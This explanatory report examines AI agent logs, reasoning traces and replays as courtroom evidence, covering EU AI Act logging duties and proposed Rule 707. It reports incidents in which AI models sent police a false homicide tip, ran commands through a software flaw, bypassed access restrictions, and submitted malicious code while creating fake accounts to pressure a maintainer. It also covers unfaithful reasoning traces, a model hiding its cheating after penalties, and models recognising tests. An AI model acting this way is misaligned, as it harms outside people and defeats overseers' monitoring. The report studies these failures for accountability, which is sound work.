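An exchange's order records serve this purpose in trading cases. For an agent, the second record could come from a mail server, a bank or the company that supplies the model. Approvals also need a second record. Zhao describes an email with a confirmation logged in the agent's own chat window but none on the separate server that was supposed to issue permissions. Priya's approval would be stronger evidence if a separate system had stored it with the recipient's address and a hash of each file.

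An injured person needs less evidence to disprove a company's general claim about its agent than the company needs to support it. If the company says that a person approves every external email, one such email without an approval disproves the claim, provided that the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the company has to account for every external email in the period. Zhao would call the claim undecidable if the company had lost the relevant approval records. A court would still have to rule, so the party with the burden of proof would lose.

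### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that sends emails for an architecture firm would normally not count as high-risk.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, mainly developers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
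| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organizations that use the system | Keep the logs they control for the same minimum period, and monitor how the system operates |

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but a regulation adopted that July postponed them. According to Zhao, the Article 12 duty will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 19 and 26 follow the same timetable.

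Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies little about what to record. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and these include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent could arguably comply with a log that omits the arguments of the agent's tool calls.

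Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the new EU product liability directive, an injured person has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The *Benavides* plaintiffs asked Tesla for their crash data four years after the crash. A provider could follow the AI Act and have no logs left when a claim arrives, unless it already had reason to expect one.

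Voluntary guidance also covers agents that the law does not classify as high-risk. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 report on AI safety, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Logs that nobody reads

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages had a police tip form.

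Anthropic's records of the instructions, the retrieved page and the text Claude submitted were enough to reconstruct how Claude sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The instructions had a gap. They barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The records also showed that the tip was false, because Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, and the page contained no description.

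But the records did not alert anyone in time. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Two organizations had stored the tip, but the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, but a more convincing false tip might have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

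The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

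The number of records makes such incidents hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts (saved records of the model's runs) found three. It missed a group of transcripts, noticed by the company in August, that contained a fourth case from January 2026. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the EU's minimum retention period, the evidence of that case could have been gone by then.

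Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as severe as the first four. Using a model was reasonable, because a person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 77 working years. But the result depends partly on how well Claude judges the conduct of Claude models.

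Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anyone who looked for warnings would have found none and could have concluded that there were no problems. Regular status entries would help, because a gap in them would show that logging had stopped.

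When harm is hard to undo, a monitor that acts immediately is more useful than searching the log later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

People outside the company usually have no way to check the logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. Still, an injured person who does not know that an agent was involved has no reason to ask for its log.

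### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

Lawsuits against chatbot companies show how useful and how private detailed records can be. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after finding his conversations with the chatbot on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI answered that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

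Both descriptions could be accurate. The record can establish what the chatbot wrote, and the flags are evidence that OpenAI had the information to recognize the danger, but neither can show whether Adam would have lived if the software had ended the conversations.

Sewell Setzer III died in 2024 at age 14. His mother relied on similar records in her suit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the messages proved.

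Other injured people may have no access to the chats. In August 2025, a man who had talked with ChatGPT at length killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December and accused it of refusing to hand over the full conversations. A relative of the dead may have a strong claim to see such conversations, but they can also reveal the medical problems or private lives of people unconnected to the case.

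A company cannot promise users that its normal deletion schedule will always apply, because a court can order it to keep data for a lawsuit. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and feared that deleted chats contained evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, so the order affected a vast number of users who had no part in the lawsuit. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

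Delay and storage costs are weaker objections to detailed logs. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed, hash-chained entry to the log. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. If each run of an agent produces one megabyte of text and a company makes 100,000 runs a day, six months of logs take up about 18 terabytes. Storing them would cost $450 a month at an assumed monthly price of $25 per terabyte. Screenshots and large documents would raise the figure considerably, and reviewing the logs would probably cost much more than storing them.

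Legal exposure is a more serious deterrent. A full log gives plaintiffs more evidence, and courts seldom penalize a company for data its product never recorded. But a sparse log deprives the company of the kind of defense that the Katy pedal data gave Tesla. If Priya had asked the agent to send the bid, for example, the company could prove it only with a record of her instruction.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The list of tool calls, approvals, errors and versions contains relatively little private material, so a developer could keep it for as long as people can sue. Unless someone reports harm, the developer could delete the messages and documents much sooner and keep only a hash of each. If Martin later produced the bid, comparing its hash with the stored one would show whether it was the file the agent had sent.

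But a hash cannot restore a document once every copy is gone, and someone can identify a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. Early deletion can also destroy evidence before anyone discovers the harm. The false tip in Philadelphia came to light only after 81 days, so if Anthropic had kept the text of Claude's submissions for only 30 days, it would have deleted its copy before anyone told the police.

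## What an AI agent's explanation is worth as evidence

The full log of Priya's email would show that the AI agent removed the confidential label from a client's bid before sending it, but not why. If the client sued, a lawyer might offer the court any of four things as the agent's explanation.

| Explanation | What it is | What it could help a court decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
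| Reasoning trace | Text the model writes while it works | Why the agent acted | It may leave out what drove the action |
| Later account | The model's answer when someone asks about the action afterwards | Why the agent acted, but only weakly | The model may make up a plausible reason |
| Internal analysis | Measurements of activity inside the model as it processes a text | Why the agent acted | It captures only part of what the model computes |
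| Replay | A new run from the recorded inputs, unchanged or with one thing altered | Whether the harm would have happened anyway | The new run may not match the original conditions |

The record of an agent's tool calls is the best evidence of what the agent did. If the agent wrote that it had checked an address, but a complete log contains no such check, it probably didn't check.

### Reasoning traces

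Suppose the agent's trace reads, "The label is blocking the email, so I will save a copy without it." The client's lawyer would want the jury to see that line. The agent wrote it before anyone had complained, whereas B2C2's programmer had to explain his pricing rule years later. But the model generates a trace the same way it generates any other text, rather than by recording the computation behind an action. The trace can therefore be wrong about the model, just as the model's other text can be wrong about history.

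In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces include what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful trace would have included the hint. In those cases, the hint appeared in 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek R1's.

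In a 2025 experiment without planted hints, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models answered yes both times and wrote plausible reasons for each answer. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers like these in 13 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, in 0.04 percent. The same Claude model did badly on Chen's test and very well on Arcuschin's, so a judge could not rely on a single figure for how faithful traces are.

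Traces are more trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models doing such tasks struggled to keep incriminating steps out of the trace. Removing a label is easy, so Priya's agent would not have needed to write down its reason.

Developers can also accidentally make traces less revealing. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, researchers penalized a model during training when its trace showed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it. An expert who relies on a trace should find out whether the developer rewarded or penalized the model during training for what its traces contained.

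Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described reading models' reasoning traces as a promising but imperfect safety method that might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their traces contained, which makes a deliberately misleading trace less likely. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their traces, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable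 guide to what AI systems are doing.

Models often leave out what influenced them, so a damaging statement in a trace is usually stronger evidence than the absence of one. Even a damaging statement has to be interpreted carefully, because models also write down ideas that they then abandon.

An inaccurate trace can still be good evidence against a developer. If Priya's agent had written about removing labels in dozens of earlier runs, and the developer had stored those traces, the developer had a reason to investigate, much as reports of earlier crashes gave Tesla one.

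### Later accounts and internal analysis

If a lawyer asked the agent why it removed the label, the model would read the log and write a plausible reason, as an outsider might, because it has no access to the run beyond the text it is given. If the developer had replaced the model since then, the answer would come from a different system.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a clear example of a model giving a false account of how it reached an answer. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying. But when the researchers analyzed the activity inside the model, they found that one set of components had estimated the total while another had worked out the last digit.

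The researchers looked for patterns of activity that seemed to represent something, such as a number ending in 9, then suppressed or boosted those patterns to see whether the answer changed. This method can expose a false trace as well as a false account. When they gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer, it wrote out steps leading to that answer. The analysis showed that it had worked backward from the suggestion.

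An analysis like this would be hard to get in front of a jury. The researchers reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. The method also requires the model's weights, which often only the developer has. A judge applying Rule 702 would ask how often the method is wrong, and nobody has established an error rate for agents.

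### How a replay works

A replay tests what the model does without relying on what it writes about itself. An engineer puts the model back into the recorded situation many times and counts how often it causes the harm, then changes one thing, such as adding a warning, and counts again.

To replay what an agent did, an engineer needs the exact version of the model, which the developer must have kept. The engineer also needs the model's settings, including any developer instructions hidden from users, and everything the model had read by the time it acted. The tools' original responses must have been saved too, since web pages and inboxes will have changed by the time of a lawsuit. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a replay also requires these other records.

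Saved tool responses work only while the new run follows the original run. If the agent opens a file it didn't open in the original run, there is no recorded response. The engineer must then connect the agent to a copy of the original system or have another program invent a realistic response, which may be wrong.

A new run often will not follow the old one, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same inputs. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one partly at random. A one-word difference early in the run can lead to a different tool call.

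Even when engineers set the software to always take the most probable option, its runs may differ. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and the grouping can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 word fragments were the same every time. After its engineers rewrote the software to group the calculations consistently, all 1,000 answers matched.

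Small differences between a replay and the original run add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of matching the original, only 36 percent of replays will match it all the way through. A single replay is weak evidence, because an agent that causes harm in one run out of five will usually behave well in any one test. It is more useful to replay the task many times and measure how often the harm occurs.

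### Eighteen harmful replays in a hundred

Suppose an expert replays Priya's request 100 times with the same version of the agent and everything else as recorded. In 18 replays, the agent removes the label and emails the bid. The expert then changes the developer's instructions to warn the agent never to alter a confidentiality label, and replays the request another 100 times. The agent sends the bid in three of those replays.

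The warning very probably works. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide in fewer than 1 in 500 such comparisons. The rates are less certain. With 100 runs of each kind, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 27 percent without the warning and from 1 to 8 percent with it.

The court has to decide about one particular run, in which the agent did send the bid. Even if all three of the runs that were harmful with the warning would also have been harmful without it, the warning would have prevented the other 15 of the 18 harmful runs that lacked it. That is 83 percent, well over the 50 percent that the burden of proof requires. But 83 percent is an estimate, and a standard margin of error runs from about 45 to 95 percent. A defense expert would point out that the low end is below 50 percent. With 1,000 replays with the warning and 1,000 without it, the same rates would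 raise the low end to about 76 percent.

These numbers cannot show whether the warning would have prevented the harm in Priya's run or whether hers was one of the few runs that would have gone wrong anyway. They also do not show why the agent removed the label. The developer could not use the 82 harmless replays as a defense, because the harmful run did happen.

The calculation also assumes that the replays resemble the original run. If the developer had not kept the agent's hidden instructions and the expert had to guess them, the 18 percent figure might apply to a different agent. An American judge would probably consider that objection under the substantial similarity test.

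If the expert started each replay when the rule blocked the bid, rather than at Priya's request, the rate would probably be higher, because the agent would already have tried to attach the wrong file. The later start would be better for testing a safeguard that acts after the block, but starting from Priya's request gives a better idea of how dangerous the agent was for ordinary users.

The replays are also evidence of what the developer could have foreseen. At a harm rate of 18 percent, a developer who had run this task 20 times before release would have had a 98 percent chance of seeing the agent send the bid at least once. That damages the developer's case only if a reasonable developer would have thought to test a similar task.

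### The Mythos 5 replays

AISI has used replays to investigate a real incident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running with some safeguards turned off. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond that task in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

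In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The model's own text referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggested a simple explanation, that it attacked them because it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

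Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). In long tasks, the model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary so that it can continue. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A program without internet access simulated the tools' responses.

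The model continued the attack in every run the team observed, even with 16 such edits. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent. In a lawsuit, these results would suggest that more information about the maintainer would not have prevented the attack, but an explicit ban probably would have.

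The replays do not quite prove that the mistake about the "personas" was irrelevant, because Mythos 5 may have disregarded the correction. It sometimes kept describing the maintainer as simulated after the edited summary made clear that this was false.

The team also tried asking the model about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the team gave it the same information and told it to resume work, it still attacked. A lawyer who had only questioned the model would have wrongly concluded that it would stop once given the facts.

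The wording of the question also affected the result. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked despite answering that doing so would harm real people. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behavior.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its answers. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the team found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The team sees this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably caused by training that favors finishing the task, but acknowledges that its evidence about the training is indirect.

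The traces were no more reliable. Models had explicitly considered possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. A trace that does not mention harm is therefore poor evidence that the model had no information about it.

A defense lawyer could object that the ban in these replays was in a summary of earlier work, whereas a developer or user would normally put it in the instructions, where it might have worked better. The lawyer could also object that the replays began late in the run, when the model was about to submit the code, so they cannot show how often the model would reach that point.

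Models may also behave differently if they recognize a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. In their separate test of 100 invented scenarios, the model wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool responses were fabricated.

That separate test could also help a plaintiff who has to show that a safer design was possible, though some models may have held back for other reasons. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the scenario was a test, which may explain some of their restraint. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so they may have been less capable rather than safer.

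### Proposed Rule 707

An engineer who testifies about replays in a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702. The proposed Rule 707 covers cases where a party offers AI output without an expert. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to any "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to Furman, most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

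The committee's May 2026 redraft covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it, unless exceptional circumstances allowed the judge to accept other proof. In the draft note, the committee wrote that a judge should usually exclude the output if nobody can explain the process behind it. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The committee also wants judges to consider what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

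Rule 707 would cover only some of the evidence about an agent. A list of tool calls would normally be an ordinary machine record, because it is not an opinion. The agent's later account of why it removed the label is closer to an expert's opinion about how a system works. A party that offered the account as proof of the agent's actual reason would probably have to satisfy the rule, and the experiments on false accounts would make that difficult.

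Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon, if it ever does. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that supervises the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the evidence committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

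### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organization makes about them based on the output of a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

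The architecture firm's client could not use Article 86 because nobody had used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. A woman whose bank refused her a loan after an AI agent assessed her application could probably use it. The bank might tell her that the agent had scored the application and that her short employment record had counted against her most. It would not have to explain what had happened inside the model. But if the bank had just asked the model to explain the result and passed on its answer, the explanation might be false even if it was clear.

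The bank could give her better information by replaying the application with two more years of employment and seeing how often the result changed. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar idea under data protection law in a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

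Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so data protection law may remain more important in practice. Whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027 is also doubtful, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses.

### Do courts need the agent's reasons?

The Mythos 5 replays support the view that courts should focus more on how an agent behaves in tests than on why it acted, since both sides can repeat a replay but can't cross-examine a trace. Product liability law already allows this to some extent. In *Benavides*, Mary Cummings could testify about the car's behavior without knowing how its programs interacted.

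The main objection is that liability often depends on reasons. Negligence generally requires a danger that the developer should have foreseen, and *Quoine* depended on what a programmer had known. A harm rate of 18 percent does not show whether the developer knew about the problem or who caused it. If someone had hidden text in a project file telling the agent to remove the label, that person might be more to blame than the developer. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

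That objection applies much more strongly to people's reasons than to the model's. In a negligence claim, the court has to know what the developer's staff learned from their tests and why they released the agent anyway. It can get this from emails, test reports and testimony without knowing why the model made a particular tool call. To learn whether hidden text was responsible, an expert could delete the text and replay the run. Human reasons can also be hard to establish because, as Zhao points out, even complete records of an approval cannot show what the approver understood.

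Sometimes a replay is impossible because the developer has deleted that version of the model. In other cases, the harm may be too rare to reproduce. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, an expert would need about 30,000 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. The reasoning trace might then be the only direct evidence of why the agent acted, and the court would have to decide how much to trust it.
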